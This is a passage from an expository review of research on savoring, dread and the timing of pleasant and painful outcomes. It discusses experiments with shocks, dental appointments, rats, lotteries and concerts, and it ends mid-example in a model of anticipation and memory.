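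The answers about ketchup differed much more. People waiting for a fireworks display in Boston imagined that a professor would pay them, in cash that day, to eat three fluid ounces of ketchup. Of those asked to choose a time, 81 percent chose later that day over the next day or in three months. When others named a price for each time, only 14 percent asked for the least money to eat it that day. Many gave the same price for all three times, but most of the rest wanted more money to eat it that day. These prices fit ordinary discounting, even though the choices suggested that people wanted to avoid dread.

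Low ability doesn't seem to explain the conflict. The survey included a ten-question intelligence test, and the gap between choices and prices was just as large among people who scored five or more.

But savoring and dread can still appear when people name prices. In Loewenstein's 1987 surveys, the prices people named for both the kiss and the hamster cages showed the opposite of ordinary discounting.

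### When the outcome is money

Another of Frederick and Loewenstein's studies asked 181 Princeton students to imagine joining a year-long medical study. One laboratory would pay $2,000 now and $1,000 at the end. A second would pay $1,000 now, and the students filled in the final payment that would make its offer equally good. Someone who liked rising payments would accept less than $2,000 at the end, but only four students wrote a figure that low. The average answer was $2,711, so students wanted an extra $1,711 in a year for giving up $1,000 now, an interest rate of 71 percent. A few very high answers may have raised the average, but that rate is far higher than a bank would pay.

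This doesn't show that pricing removed a preference for improvement, because people often want money sooner even when they choose between series instead of pricing them. Scholten, Read and Sanborn (2016), in *Cumulative Weighing of Time in Intertemporal Tradeoffs*, review two experiments with real payments in which people chose between series such as $32 followed by $16 and the same sums in reverse. People chose the falling series 80 percent of the time in one experiment and 62 percent in the other. In their own study, 520 British adults chose between hypothetical payments over three years, and about three-quarters preferred £800, £400 and £200 to the same amounts in the opposite order.

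None of these payments was labeled as wages, rent or any other kind of income. In the salary survey, most people preferred the rising series. Scholten and colleagues say it isn't entirely clear why the results differ. The salary survey used large sums and showed bar charts to museum visitors, while the experiments with real payments used small sums and showed tables to students. But the preference for rising income is also stronger for earnings than for rent or lottery winnings, perhaps because people expect wages to go up. So someone could have a settled preference for a rising salary and still want unlabeled money as early as possible.

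Another of their results is harder to explain this way. They offered 703 people a choice between £800 in two years and two payments of £400, one in one year and one in three. When the table left the years without payments blank, 43 percent chose the two payments. When it showed £0 in those years, 61 percent did. The zeros added no information, but they changed which option the majority chose.

### A rule against paying to wait

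One explanation for the dinner prices is that people follow a rule about money that doesn't suit the question. Amir and Ariely (2007), in *Decisions by Rules*, asked 30 business students which trade-offs they would find unacceptable on a shopping website. Sixty percent ruled out paying more for slower delivery, and some called the idea wrong or absurd. Refusing to pay more for a delay is sensible for most goods, but a person who enjoys looking forward to a concert may gain from a later date.

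They asked 160 people to compare seeing their favorite band in concert that day with seeing it two weeks later. Fifty-eight percent picked the later date when asked which would give them more pleasure overall, but only 19 percent did when asked which they would pay more for. In a follow-up, most people expected similar ticket prices for both dates, which suggests that the difference didn't arise because people assumed the earlier concert would cost more.

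In another experiment, some people said which concert they would drive farther to buy tickets for. A long drive, like paying, means giving something up, but these people were about as willing to wait as those asked about pleasure. The reluctance to wait therefore seems to come from thinking about paying money, not from having to give something up.

Amir and Ariely also asked some people to answer with their first thought and others to think carefully. Careful thought had little effect on answers about pleasure. But people who thought carefully about what they would pay were as likely to pick the later concert as the earlier one, and their answers no longer differed significantly from the answers about pleasure. This suggests that the question about payment had obscured a preference that people could recover by thinking.

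A rule about value may affect choices even when nobody mentions a price. Frederick and Loewenstein describe a 1999 study in which the psychologist Christopher Hsee compared two series of four dinners. One rose in value from $20 to $27, $38 and $50. The other fell from $50 to $42, $33 and $20, and was worth $10 more in total. Sixty-eight percent of people predicted that the rising series would be the better experience, but 51 percent chose the falling one. Some of them may have felt it would be foolish to turn down the extra $10, even though they expected to enjoy the falling series less.

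Pricing can also make people more patient. In *Evaluation Scale or Output Format* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2022), 53 students considered pairs of payments, a smaller one sooner and a larger one later. They chose the later payment 29 percent of the time, but when they had to name a price for each, they priced the later one higher 53 percent of the time. When they only had to say which payment they would bid more for, they picked the later one 30 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that having to produce a number caused the difference. The questions about the concert and the French dinner asked only which option people would pay more for, so this explanation doesn't work for them. A rule against paying to delay a pleasure fits those answers better.

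### No settled preference, or a hidden one

If pricing merely hides what people want, asking both questions together should help them notice the conflict and keep their real preference. Frederick and Loewenstein tried this with the two dinners. Of 140 Princeton students who answered both questions, 131 gave consistent answers, and about two-thirds put the French dinner first in both. The students seem to have adjusted their preference to match the price. The order of the questions also mattered. When students were asked about payment first, 76 percent said they would pay more to have the French dinner first, compared with 56 percent when they were asked about preference first.

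This is good evidence that many of these students had no firm view about the dinners. Choices can be unstable even for familiar things. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (2024) reports an experiment in which people chose between pairs of snacks, and some pairs came up twice. The longer the gap before a pair came up again, the less likely people were to pick the same snack, even within a single session.

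But the preference for improvement can't come entirely from the wording of questions. Blanchard and colleagues found that monkeys, which were given no verbal questions, chose rising series of juice rewards over flat ones, and this preference didn't detectably change from session to session. However, the monkeys had to choose between whole series, and that kind of task may draw attention to the trend.

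A better test would ask the same people to choose between the series, price them and say how far they would drive, in an order that varies from person to person. The experimenters would then point out any conflict between the answers and explain that interest is irrelevant when payment for either series is due on the same day. If pricing hides a real preference, people should revise their prices and keep their choices, whichever question came first, and give the same answers a month later. If they had no settled preference, their final answers should still depend on which question came first and should often change within the month.

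The result might differ between kinds of events. When people were simply asked to choose, 81 percent wanted to eat the ketchup that day and 73 percent wanted the electric shock first, but barely half wanted the better dinner last. The preference for getting unpleasant things over with therefore seems more likely to persist in such a test than the preference for saving the better dinner for last.

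## Whether people feel the dread their choices imply

Someone who takes the first available dental appointment may be escaping weeks of worry, or may just be following a rule about getting things over with. The choice looks the same either way, so the evidence has to come from how people feel while they wait. If dread explains the choice, they should feel distress, and it should be bad enough to justify what they accept to avoid it, which in several of the main experiments is extra pain.

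Over a long wait, even mild distress can outweigh the extra pain of an earlier appointment. Suppose a patient can have a 15-minute appointment today, with pain at 60 percent of the worst dental pain imaginable, or one in 32 days with pain at 46 percent. Going today means 14 extra points of pain for 15 minutes, or 210 point-minutes. Over 32 days, less than seven minutes a day of distress at a level of 1 out of 100 would add up to the same amount. If she would have worried at a level of 10 for half an hour every day, her distress would have totaled 9,600 point-minutes, more than ten times the 900 point-minutes of pain in the earlier appointment.

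These sums assume that worry and pain can be measured on one scale and added up across moments, but they suggest that going today would be a mistake only if the month of waiting would have been almost free of worry. When the wait lasts only a few minutes, dread has to be much more intense for avoiding it to be worth extra pain.

### Watching people wait

Berns, Chappelow and colleagues (2006), in *Neurobiological substrates of dread*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging to record people's brain activity while they waited for electric shocks to the skin. People could not choose their shocks at first. When they later could, some preferred a higher voltage to a longer wait.

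Even before they had a choice, these extreme dreaders differed from people who dreaded the shock mildly in how fast activity rose in the rear part of the brain's pain network. The difference can't have come from weighing up options they didn't yet have, so something about the wait itself was different for them.

That difference may have reflected attention rather than fear. Berns and colleagues concluded that dread comes partly from the attention people give to the physical sensation they expect, and not simply from fear or anxiety. Someone can concentrate on where a shock will land without being very unhappy. The scans also can't show whether the wait was bad enough to justify choosing the stronger shock, because brain activity and voltage have no common unit.

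People do say that such waits feel bad. In *Fear, anxiety, and the extended amygdala*, another imaging study, people watched numbers on a screen for up to 30 seconds, knowing that a shock, an unpleasant photograph and a sound such as a scream would follow. They felt more fear and anxiety than when they expected something harmless. The feelings were especially strong when the numbers came in random order, so that people could not tell when the shock would arrive.

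### Paying with pain for a shorter wait

Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2013), in *Dread and the Disvalue of Future Pain*, let 35 people choose between bursts of 3 to 12 moderately painful shocks to the hand, delivered at different times up to about 15 minutes later. The earlier burst had more shocks in half of the choices and fewer in the other half. Someone who ignored timing would always pick the smaller burst, which was the later one half the time, while someone who always wanted the pain sooner would get the larger burst half the time.

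Story and colleagues excluded two people who didn't find the shocks unpleasant. The other 33 picked the later burst only 29 percent of the time and the larger one 33 percent of the time. They often accepted additional real pain to have it sooner.

There were large differences between people behind the average. Eight of the 33 picked the earlier burst every time, so the experiment did not establish how much pain they would accept. The other 25 must have picked the later burst just under 40 percent of the time. Twelve of these 25 tended to want the shocks sooner. Seven showed no clear preference about timing and picked the smaller burst 88 percent of the time. Four tended to put the shocks off. The last two wanted the shocks sooner when the gap between the options was fairly short, but became more willing to wait as it grew.

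Story and colleagues also tested how dread builds up. If every minute of waiting is equally bad, total dread grows steadily with the delay, and even a pinprick would become unbearable if it were far enough away. If dread rises as the pain approaches, as in Loewenstein's model, an extra minute at the start of a long wait adds little. Suppose the last minute adds 1 unit of dread, and each earlier minute adds 80 percent as much as the one after it. A wait of 5 minutes then produces about 3.4 units, 15 minutes about 4.8 and 30 minutes about 5.0. If every minute added 1 unit, the totals would be 5, 15 and 30.

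People's choices fit rising dread better. Their preference for the earlier burst grew as the gap between the options increased from short to medium, but not detectably from medium to long. Story and colleagues also scored several models on how well they fit the choices, with a penalty for extra parameters. The table shows how much each model improved on one in which timing doesn't matter, and includes results from their survey of 30 people about dental appointments.

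| Model | Real shocks | Imagined dental pain |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting without dread | −124 | 7 |
| The same cost for any delay | 368 | 373 |
| Constant dread | 689 | 676 |
| Rising dread | 988 | 755 |

Rising dread also matches people's physical responses. Story and colleagues cite experiments in which people knew when a shock would come, and their sweating and heart rate rose faster and faster as it approached.

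In the dental survey, people made 70 choices between an appointment today and one up to 237 days later, with different amounts of pain. The instructions said that the timing would not affect their dental health and that every date fit their schedule. People picked the later appointment 38 percent of the time. Half of the people clearly preferred to go sooner, 12 showed no clear preference and three preferred to wait.

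Nobody in the survey switched from hurrying to postponing as the delay grew. Loewenstein's explanation of why people put off the dentist until a reminder comes requires such a switch. But at an ordinary discount rate, his model predicts a change so slow that 237 days may be too short to detect it.

Changing the description of the shocks changed the choices a little. In one block of trials, people read how many shocks each burst had above a baseline of 2. In the other, they read how many it had below a maximum of 14. The same 11 shocks were therefore described as either 9 extra or 3 fewer. People picked the earlier burst 74 percent of the time when they read about extra pain and 67 percent when they read about relief. All nine people who showed a clear effect in this direction were among the 14 who preferred to have the pain sooner for at least some delays. The relief wording therefore seems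 to have weakened an existing preference. If the preference had come entirely from the wording, it should have appeared in other people too.

Story and colleagues' best explanation is that thinking about relief makes dread build up more slowly. But they asked people to rate the shocks, not the waits, so the wording may have changed people's answers without changing how they felt.

The design also makes it hard to say what people gained by taking a burst early. Each of the 95 choices in a session led to a burst. Bursts from earlier choices kept arriving while people made new ones, and even trials without a burst brought an average of two shocks. Someone who took one burst early still had dozens to come, so she can't have gained much peace of mind. Perhaps people dread each burst separately, as is assumed in the models. Or they may have followed a rule about getting pain over with, even though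 it did them little good here.

### Bad news about a date that cannot move

In *Feelings of dread and intertemporal choice*, Harris (2012) reported five studies of a wider range of unpleasant events. Most people wanted to postpone losing money or property. Preferences varied much more for pain, embarrassment and social rejection, which many people wanted to face immediately and some wanted to put off as long as possible. People who hurried one of these experiences tended to hurry the others, but this tendency was unrelated to how soon they wanted rewards. Like Frederick and Loewenstein's results for massages and headaches, this counts against the idea that each person has a single discount rate.

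Money may be different partly for practical reasons. In *Waiting is painful*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2022) asked Chinese students when in the next year they would prefer to lose a sum of money. Forty-six percent wanted to lose 10 yuan immediately, but only 11 percent wanted to lose 10,000 yuan right away. Those facing the larger loss more often explained that they didn't have the money yet.

Harris also asked when people would want to learn about a very unpleasant event whose date could not change. This tests dread better than asking when the event should happen. Moving a painful event to an earlier date gives people less time to prepare and makes it less likely that something will cancel it. It also satisfies anyone who just likes to get things done. If people choose only when they hear the news, the event stays the same, and the main difference is what they know and feel while they wait.

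According to Sun and colleagues, Harris asked people when they would want to find out how painful a vaccination would be, and most chose immediately before it. A wish to avoid dread gives people a reason to delay the news, which a rule about getting things over with does not. Harris's last study tracked dread over time in real and imagined experiences, and she found the results consistent with her explanation.

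An experiment with real shocks seems to point the other way. In *Beliefs and Utility* (2016), published in a journal in 2024 as *Attention and Dread*, Falk and Zimmermann had people choose five of ten sealed envelopes. Half of the ten contained a red card and half a blue one. In the basic version, three or more red cards meant a series of 30 painful shocks, starting 15 minutes later. People could see their cards immediately or after 12 minutes, and a large majority wanted to see them immediately.

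Dread alone doesn't predict that people will want the news early. Suppose 12 minutes of knowing that the shocks are coming causes 10 units of dread, knowing that they aren't causes none, and a 50 percent chance causes 5. Seeing the cards early then means an even chance of 10 or 0, which averages 5, the same as not knowing. People have a reason to want the news early if not knowing is worse than this average, for example if it is as bad as 8 units of dread. Uncertainty seems to be unpleasant. In Huang, Shang and colleagues' *Dread of uncertain pain* (2017), a cue that led to a shock half the time caused high anxiety.

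Other results suggest that relief from uncertainty wasn't the only motive. Falk and Zimmermann varied the number of red cards that would bring the shocks, so in some groups the chance of getting them was either 99.6 percent or 0.4 percent. These people could learn almost nothing from the cards, but the odds didn't seem to affect when people wanted to see them. Some people may have been curious. But each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

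Participants were more likely to choose late news when they had something else to think about. Some spent the 12 minutes on a general-knowledge quiz with cash prizes, at a separate computer from which they couldn't see the shock device. They chose to see the cards late much more often than a comparison group that had to sit in front of the device with nothing to do. This could also explain why Harris's respondents preferred late news. A person with a vaccination next month can forget about it for most of the month, and learning that it will hurt makes this harder. Someone sitting beside a shock machine will think about the shocks anyway, so they have little reason to delay the news. Both results fit Berns and colleagues' view that dread depends on attention.

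### Two weeks before a presentation

Waiting can also harm people by keeping them from concentrating on other things. *Pain Now or Later* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2015) uses "outgrowth" for the extra burden that people expect when an unpleasant event is delayed. This burden includes distress and rumination (being unable to stop thinking about the event).

Researchers asked 75 students whether they would want an exam moved from the next day to three days later. Two-thirds did not. Of the reasons these students gave, 26 percent were about distraction from other things and 21 percent were about anxiety and stress. Another 29 percent were about what might change in the meantime, such as forgetting what they had studied. If distraction matters in itself, a student who can't work because she keeps thinking about the exam has lost something even if her mood is fine. But the students gave these reasons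 after they had answered, and may have been justifying an answer they had reached in some other way.

Sun and colleagues also recorded feelings during a real wait. Thirty-one graduate students rated their emotions on each of the 14 evenings before a ten-minute presentation worth 80 percent of a course grade, and again on the day. As the presentation approached, the students became more anxious, worried, stressed and afraid, and less happy. Their anger hardly changed, so they weren't just rating every negative emotion higher.

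Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that choosing to have a bad event early isn't a bias, at least for feelings during the wait. That goes too far, because they didn't ask these students how anxious they expected to be or what they would give up to present sooner. Some of the stress may also have come from preparing the talk, and an earlier date would have left less time to prepare, whereas a dental patient has nothing to prepare.

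In a separate study, 256 students imagined receiving a 40-volt shock and marked on a line the total mental and physical pain they expected. One group compared a shock now with one in a week, and their average ratings were 6.0 and 8.6. The other group compared a shock in one week with one in two weeks, and their averages were 6.5 and 7.7. The paper also reports that 82 percent of the first group expected the immediate shock to hurt more, which is hard to reconcile with that group's averages and may be an error.

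One group therefore rated the shock in one week 8.6 and the other rated it 6.5, although the shock and the wait were the same. The students seem to have been expressing which option was worse rather than estimating a definite amount of dread. Such ratings can explain a choice but can't show that people gave up the right amount for it.

Dread also influences choices less when the pain is worse. In the 2022 paper, Sun and colleagues asked 234 students when they would want one of four painful experiences. Fifty-four percent wanted an injection immediately, but only 27 percent wanted a tooth extraction right away. The share of reasons that mentioned dread fell from 55 percent for the injection to 38 percent for the extraction, while the share that mentioned simply avoiding the pain rose from 4 to 20 percent.

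Loewenstein's formula doesn't predict this pattern. It multiplies the dread and the pain itself by the same number, so doubling the pain shouldn't change the best date for it. An extraction does last longer than an injection, which in his model is a reason to delay it. But students may also refuse to face a severe pain today even if they expect the wait to be miserable.

### Rats that prefer an earlier shock

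A study of rats shows how a preference for earlier pain could have nothing to do with dread. Zech, Schäble and Kalenscher (2022), in *Discounting of Future Rewards and Punishments in Rats*, put rats in a maze with two arms. Whichever arm a rat entered, it got both a shock and some food. Three experiments, each with a different group of about 20 to 25 rats, varied when these came, in seconds after the rat entered:

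| Experiment | One arm | Other arm | Chose the first arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shock at 1, food at 21 | Shock at 20, food at 21 | 54.9% |
| 2 | Shock at 1, food at 2 | Shock at 20, food at 21 | 51.9% |
| 3 | Shock at 1, food at 2 | Shock at 1, food at 21 | 45.1% |

In the first experiment, the rats preferred the earlier shock when the food came at the same time in both arms, which on its own looks like dread. In the second, one arm offered both an earlier shock and earlier food. If the rats dreaded the shock, they should have preferred that arm, but they showed no clear preference. In the third, they chose to wait longer for the same food although both shocks came at once, which neither dread nor discounting can explain.

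Zech and colleagues suggest that a shock makes food less attractive when the food follows soon after. In the first and third experiments, the rats preferred the arm with the longer gap between shock and food. In the second, the gap was the same in both arms. This explanation fits all three experiments, but they proposed it after seeing the results. Another possible explanation for the first result is that rats can time a shock more accurately when it comes soon, and so can brace for it better.

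The preferences differed from chance by only about five percentage points, and the waits lasted seconds. In an older experiment with a longer delay, rats did prefer an early shock followed by early food, so dread could still play a part in longer waits. But people may also want to keep pain away from pleasure. A worker who books a filling for the morning instead of the late afternoon may want to keep the pain from spoiling her dinner, rather than to avoid a day of worry.

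### What the choices alone prove

Someone who takes 12 shocks now instead of 9 later has shown that she will accept at least three extra shocks to avoid the delay, but not why. In *Social discounting of pain*, Story, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020) use "dread" as a label for choosing pain sooner, without assuming that anyone feels anything, and they note that the same part of their model could represent any drawback of waiting. If dread means only this choice, nobody can be mistaken about it. But if the choice also reflects a forecast of distress, that forecast can be wrong, and checking it requires a record of how the wait felt.

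Berns and colleagues come closest to showing whether people feel the dread their choices imply, because they observed the same people waiting and then choosing. Their extreme dreaders probably chose as they did to avoid dread they really felt. Evidence from ordinary life is less specific. *Asymmetric anticipatory emotions and economic preferences*, which found dread to be stronger than savoring, compares people's anticipatory feelings with their general attitudes to risk and time, not with what they would give up to shorten a particular wait.

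A patient waiting a month for a filling has more to distract her than someone waiting for pain in a scanner. If she chooses to have the filling today instead, she may well be overestimating how often she would worry. But even if she is wrong by a wide margin, she could still have chosen well, since a few minutes of slight worry each day for a month would outweigh the extra pain of going today.

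## Whether waiting for something good is pleasant

If a month of mild worry can justify having a filling today, a month of mild pleasure could justify putting off a treat. But the pleasure may not be as strong as the worry, because waiting for something you want can be frustrating as well as exciting.

The choices that suggest savoring are also weaker evidence than those that suggest dread. People in the shock experiments accepted real pain to shorten a wait, but the students in Loewenstein's survey who valued a kiss from a film star more in three days than today were only imagining the kiss.

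### Expecting to be richer or poorer

In *Asymmetric anticipatory emotions and economic preferences*, Chris Dawson and Samuel Johnson compared savoring and dread using a British survey of the same people, repeated every year from 1991. They had 125,026 observations of 13,969 people, about nine per person. Each year, people said whether they expected to be financially better off, worse off or about the same a year later, and how their finances compared with the year before. They also answered 12 questions about distress, such as whether they had recently lost much sleep over worry. Dawson and Johnson converted these 12 answers into a well-being score from 0 to 36.

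They compared each person's scores in different years, so that people who are always both cheerful and hopeful about money would not distort the result. The table shows the average difference from years in which the person expected, or reported, no change:

| Financial situation | Change in well-being |
|---|---|
| Expects to be worse off in a year | −0.582 |
| Expects to be better off in a year | +0.094 |
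| Is worse off than a year ago | −1.063 |
| Is better off than a year ago | +0.519 |

People did feel slightly better when they expected more money, but expecting less money had about six times as large an effect.

Loss aversion can explain part of this gap. Actual losses mattered about twice as much as actual gains, so if anticipation were proportional to the event, expecting a loss would also matter about twice as much as expecting a gain. Dawson and Johnson attribute the remaining factor of three to dread being in itself a stronger feeling than savoring. Expecting a loss had 55 percent of the effect of an actual loss, while expecting a gain had only 18 percent of the effect of an actual gain, which is the same factor of three.

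The factor of three is imprecise because the effect of expecting a gain could plausibly be anywhere from 0.026 to 0.163. If the other figures are right, dread in itself could be from 1.7 to 11 times as strong.

A bigger problem is that the survey had no questions about how large a change people expected, or how sure they were of it. Some of those who expected to be worse off may have been about to lose their jobs, while many of those who expected to be better off may have been hoping for a small raise. Dawson and Johnson tried to allow for this by using people's circumstances in the following year. But someone already having a bad year may expect money trouble because she feels low. And the questionnaire covers worry but not excitement, so it may miss some savoring.

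Money is also hard to savor, as Loewenstein argued, because it brings no particular moment to look forward to. The small effect of expecting a better year financially is therefore weak evidence about how people feel in the week before a concert.

The survey also suggests that savoring and dread are related. People whose well-being rose more when they expected gains tended to suffer more when they expected losses, with a correlation of about 0.43. This fits Loewenstein's idea that some people picture the future more vividly than others. But Frederick and Loewenstein found almost no relation between wanting headaches early and saving massages for later, two preferences that should have been related if vividness also guided people's plans.

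### Excitement mixed with impatience

Savoring is weak partly because waiting for a treat is often unpleasant. Hardisty and Weber (2020), in *Impatience and Savoring vs. Dread*, report three main studies and twelve supplementary ones on how people feel about future events. People enjoyed imagining a good event but disliked waiting for it, while for a bad event they disliked both. Overall, anticipation was strongly negative for bad events and only weakly positive for good ones.

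This could produce a large gap even if people imagined good and bad events equally vividly. Suppose imagining the good event adds 2 units a day, imagining the bad one subtracts 2, and having to wait subtracts 1 in either case. Waiting for the good event is then worth 2 − 1 = 1 unit a day, and waiting for the bad one is worth −2 − 1 = −3. The second effect is three times the size of the first, which is the same ratio Dawson and Johnson found. They also mention mixed feelings as a likely cause.

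Impatience of this kind can cancel the reason for delaying a treat. In the earlier illustration of Loewenstein's model, savoring on the eve of an event was worth 10 percent of its value per day, and the discount was 1 percent. If impatience offsets 9.5 percent a day, the remaining 0.5 percent is less than the discount, so the person should have the treat now.

For other people, savoring may be stronger than impatience. In an earlier working paper, *Kisses vs. Shocks*, Hardisty and Weber found that the more people enjoyed thinking about an event, the more they wanted to delay it. If the participants' ratings were honest, people who put off treats mostly expect to enjoy the wait. But someone who has decided to wait may also describe waiting as pleasant to justify the decision.

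People become keener to learn the result of a lottery early as the prize gets larger, according to Ganguly and Tasoff (2017), whom Dawson and Johnson cite. Dawson and Johnson also cite Kocher, Krawczyk and van Winden (2014), who found that most people wanted to know the result of a lottery immediately but a minority preferred to find out later. Those who preferred to wait were especially optimistic about winning and more likely to feel a thrill while waiting.

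Delaying the result of a lottery is different from delaying a treat, because the news will probably be bad. Suppose that looking forward to a certain win gives 100 units of pleasure, and a ticket has a 1 percent chance of winning. If the owner's pleasure is proportional to her chances, she gets 1 unit from not knowing. Learning the result early gives her a 1 percent chance of 100 units, which also averages 1. But if the possibility of winning is enough for a daydream that gives her 20 units, learning early lowers her average pleasure from 20 units to 1. So the minority may be right to wait, but their choice is no evidence that they would enjoy waiting for a prize they had already won.

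### Concerts, laptops and winter holidays

The type of purchase seems to affect how pleasant the wait is. Kumar, Killingsworth and Gilovich (2014), in *Waiting for Merlot*, asked 97 students to think of something they planned to buy very soon. Some thought of an experience, such as a concert, and others of a possession, such as a laptop. The two kinds of purchase cost about the same. On a scale from −4 to 4, the students rated waiting for an experience at 2.64 on average and waiting for a possession at 1.37. Both waits were pleasant, but students felt more impatient when waiting for a possession.

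These students were thinking about a purchase because the researchers had asked them to. In a second study, Kumar and colleagues sent phone notifications to 2,266 adults at random times of day. Each time, people rated their happiness from 0 to 100 and said whether they were thinking about a future purchase. They said yes 19 percent of the time.

People thinking about a future experience were 2.4 points happier than people not thinking about any purchase. Some of that difference may be because cheerful people plan more outings. When Kumar and colleagues compared the same person at different times, the difference fell to 1.2 points and was no longer quite statistically significant. For possessions it was only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance. People rated their general happiness, so the ratings should already include any impatience. But a good mood may also lead people to think about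 future experiences such as concerts.

Kumar and colleagues also collected 149 news articles about people waiting in long lines. Raters who didn't know the purpose of the study judged that people in line for an experience were in a better mood and behaved better than people in line for a possession.

Waiting for possessions may cause more impatience because people could be using them already. Someone whose laptop arrives a week late loses a week of use, but a concert takes place on a set date. If so, waiting for a concert may be pleasant partly because nobody can have it sooner. The pleasure of that wait would then be a poor guide to how someone feels about a bottle of champagne she could open tonight.

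Writers on anticipation use holidays as an example more than anything else, but the evidence on them is mixed. In *Vacationers happier, but most not happier after a holiday*, Nawijn, Marchand and colleagues (2010) followed 1,530 Dutch people, 974 of whom took a trip. The travelers were happier before their trip than those who stayed at home, and Nawijn and colleagues suggest that the travelers may have been looking forward to it. After the trip, the two groups generally did not differ. This would make sense if anticipation had caused the earlier difference, but the end of a holiday could also lower people's mood for a while.

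*What Promotes the Happiness of Vacationers*, a study of 507 people in Japan, found a more lasting difference between people who traveled during the winter holidays and people who stayed at home or visited their families. The travelers scored 6.6 points higher on a well-being questionnaire at the first of three measurements and still scored 5.2 points higher at the last, after the holidays. The gap didn't change significantly over time, so most of it was probably due to lasting differences between the groups, such as income or health.

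The final days before a trip can even be worse than usual. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study that followed 96 Dutch workers for two weeks before a holiday. Their health and well-being fell in the last week, when Loewenstein's model predicts the most excitement. The fall was linked to a growing workload and was larger for women, who also had more to do at home. This rush comes from going away rather than from waiting, since someone who postpones her holiday by a month will have the same rush a month later. Still, the study shows that people with a trip to look forward to can feel worse as it approaches.

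### How good news can improve a wait

Iigaya, Story and colleagues (2016), in *The modulation of savouring by prediction error and its effects on choice*, propose that people savor a reward more after surprising news that it is coming. The idea came from experiments with pigeons. The birds chose between an option that always led to food and one that led to food only half the time but immediately signaled whether food was coming. When the delay before the food was long enough, they tended to prefer the second option. Some pecked excitedly after the signal that food was coming, but were much quieter while waiting for food that had been certain all along.

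The proposal adds one step to Loewenstein's model, in which the weight a person gives to anticipation is fixed. Here it rises with surprise:

Weight on anticipation = ordinary weight + c × size of the surprise

The surprise is the difference between how good the future looks just after the news and how good it looked just before. The number c measures how strongly surprise boosts anticipation.

Suppose a person has an even chance of a reward, and savoring a certain reward is normally worth 1 unit. If she hears nothing until the end, her savoring is worth 0.5. Now suppose she finds out at the start, and the surprise of good news doubles the weight on anticipation. Half the time she gets 2 units of savoring and half the time none, so early news doubles her average savoring to 1 without improving her chances. A longer wait gives her more savoring for the surprise to boost, so people should want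 early news more when the reward is further away. Bad news has the opposite effect if she minds missing the reward, because surprise boosts dread too.

To test whether waiting for something good is pleasant, Iigaya and colleagues gave 14 heterosexual men an even chance of seeing an erotic picture after a delay. The men could find out immediately whether the picture was coming or wait to see, and their choice affected neither the odds nor the delay. They showed no clear preference when the delay was 2.5 or 7.5 seconds, but at 20 and 40 seconds they mostly chose to find out immediately. The pattern was the same in a second experiment with 31 men, who showed no clear preference when the delay was 10 seconds or less.

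In the model, dread explains the lack of preference at short delays. The men seemed to dislike missing a picture about as much as they liked seeing one, but they felt this dread only in the last few seconds, while savoring started earlier. The answers about the kiss and the shock in Loewenstein's survey suggested the reverse, that dread begins much earlier than savoring. But missing a picture is a mild disappointment, so it may not be a good guide to how far ahead people dread pain.

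*The value of what's to come*, a later study by Iigaya, Hauser and colleagues (2020), reports brain scans of 39 men doing a similar task. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead involved in judging value, rose and fell during the wait much as the model predicted for anticipation. A dopamine-producing region of the midbrain responded to how much better or worse the news was than expected. The hippocampus, which is important for memory and imagining the future, became more active after good news and stayed that way during the wait. Its connection with the prefrontal area was stronger in men whose choices implied a larger boost from surprise.

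These results are better evidence that anticipation affects choices than that it feels good. The men didn't rate their feelings during the wait. Their informal comments suggested that good news made them more excited, but Iigaya and colleagues acknowledge that their model could have other psychological interpretations.

People may also want early news because they dislike not knowing. That would explain why they want it more when the wait is longer, since they would otherwise spend more time in doubt. Iigaya and colleagues reply that people avoid early news when the possible outcomes are unpleasant, whereas anyone who just disliked uncertainty would still want it. But most of Falk and Zimmermann's participants did want early news about painful shocks. *The neural encoding of information prediction errors during non-instrumental information seeking*, which measured electrical brain activity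 at the scalp, reports results that fit both explanations.

According to the fitted model, good news is worth most when the picture is about 25 seconds away. But the experiments tested only whether people wanted news during a wait they couldn't avoid, and none of the men chose between a picture now and a picture later.

### How much a delay can add

The small pleasure of looking forward to something can add up over a long wait, as mild dread can. Suppose someone thinks about a concert for a tenth of her waking hours over a month, and is 1.2 points happier whenever she does, as in the phone study. With 16 waking hours a day, she spends 48 hours thinking about it, which adds about 58 point-hours of happiness. A three-hour concert that raises her happiness by 20 points adds 60, so anticipation nearly doubles the total benefit. A week's holiday that raises her happiness by 10 points throughout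 adds 1,120 point-hours, and the same month of anticipation would increase that by only about 5 percent. This fits Loewenstein's prediction that brief pleasures gain the most from waiting.

The estimate for the concert is probably too high. People in the phone study thought about future purchases of any kind only 19 percent of the time, so few can have spent a tenth of their day thinking about a single concert. The 1.2 points may also be partly due to chance. Vichiengior, Ackermann and Palmer (2025) point out in *When waiting makes sense* that researchers know little about how intense anticipation is.

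The evidence that waiting is pleasant is strongest for brief experiences that people can picture and that have a definite date. It gives little reason to put off buying a laptop or receiving money. Even with a concert, the benefit comes from knowing about it in advance, so buying a ticket earlier works as well as going later. Postponing makes more sense for something a person already has, like a bottle of champagne. If she decides on Monday to open it on Saturday, she has five days to look forward to it, but if she keeps it for some special occasion, she may hardly think about it for years.

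## Whether memory favors rising or falling sequences

Once someone opens a bottle of champagne, she can no longer look forward to it, but she can remember it for the rest of her life. If she enjoys the memory, she has a reason to open the bottle sooner, because she will have longer to enjoy remembering it. But memory is also a common argument for saving the best for last, since a holiday that ends well may leave a better impression.

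One of these arguments is about the overall impression an episode leaves, and the other is about the pleasure or pain of recalling it. The impression is a retrospective evaluation, a judgment of the whole episode after it has ended, like the students' judgments of the cold-water trials. It affects experienced utility only if it changes how the person later feels or what she does. The pleasure or pain of recalling the episode is itself part of experienced utility. Someone who rates a holiday six out of ten but laughs with friends about the flooded tent for twenty years gets more pleasure from remembering it than someone who rates it nine and forgets it.

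### Adding up anticipation and memory

Suppose a series has n periods, and the outcome in period t is worth u(t) when it happens. In every earlier period, looking forward to it gives a share a of that value, and in every later period, remembering it gives a share m. There are t − 1 earlier periods and n − t later ones, so the outcome contributes:

u(t) × [1 + a(t − 1) + m(n − t)]

The value of the series is the sum of these contributions. Moving an outcome one period later adds a period of anticipation and removes a period of memory, so the number in brackets changes by a − m. If a and m are equal, order makes no difference. The best outcome should come last only if anticipation counts for more than memory.

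Take three weekends worth 1, 2 and 3:

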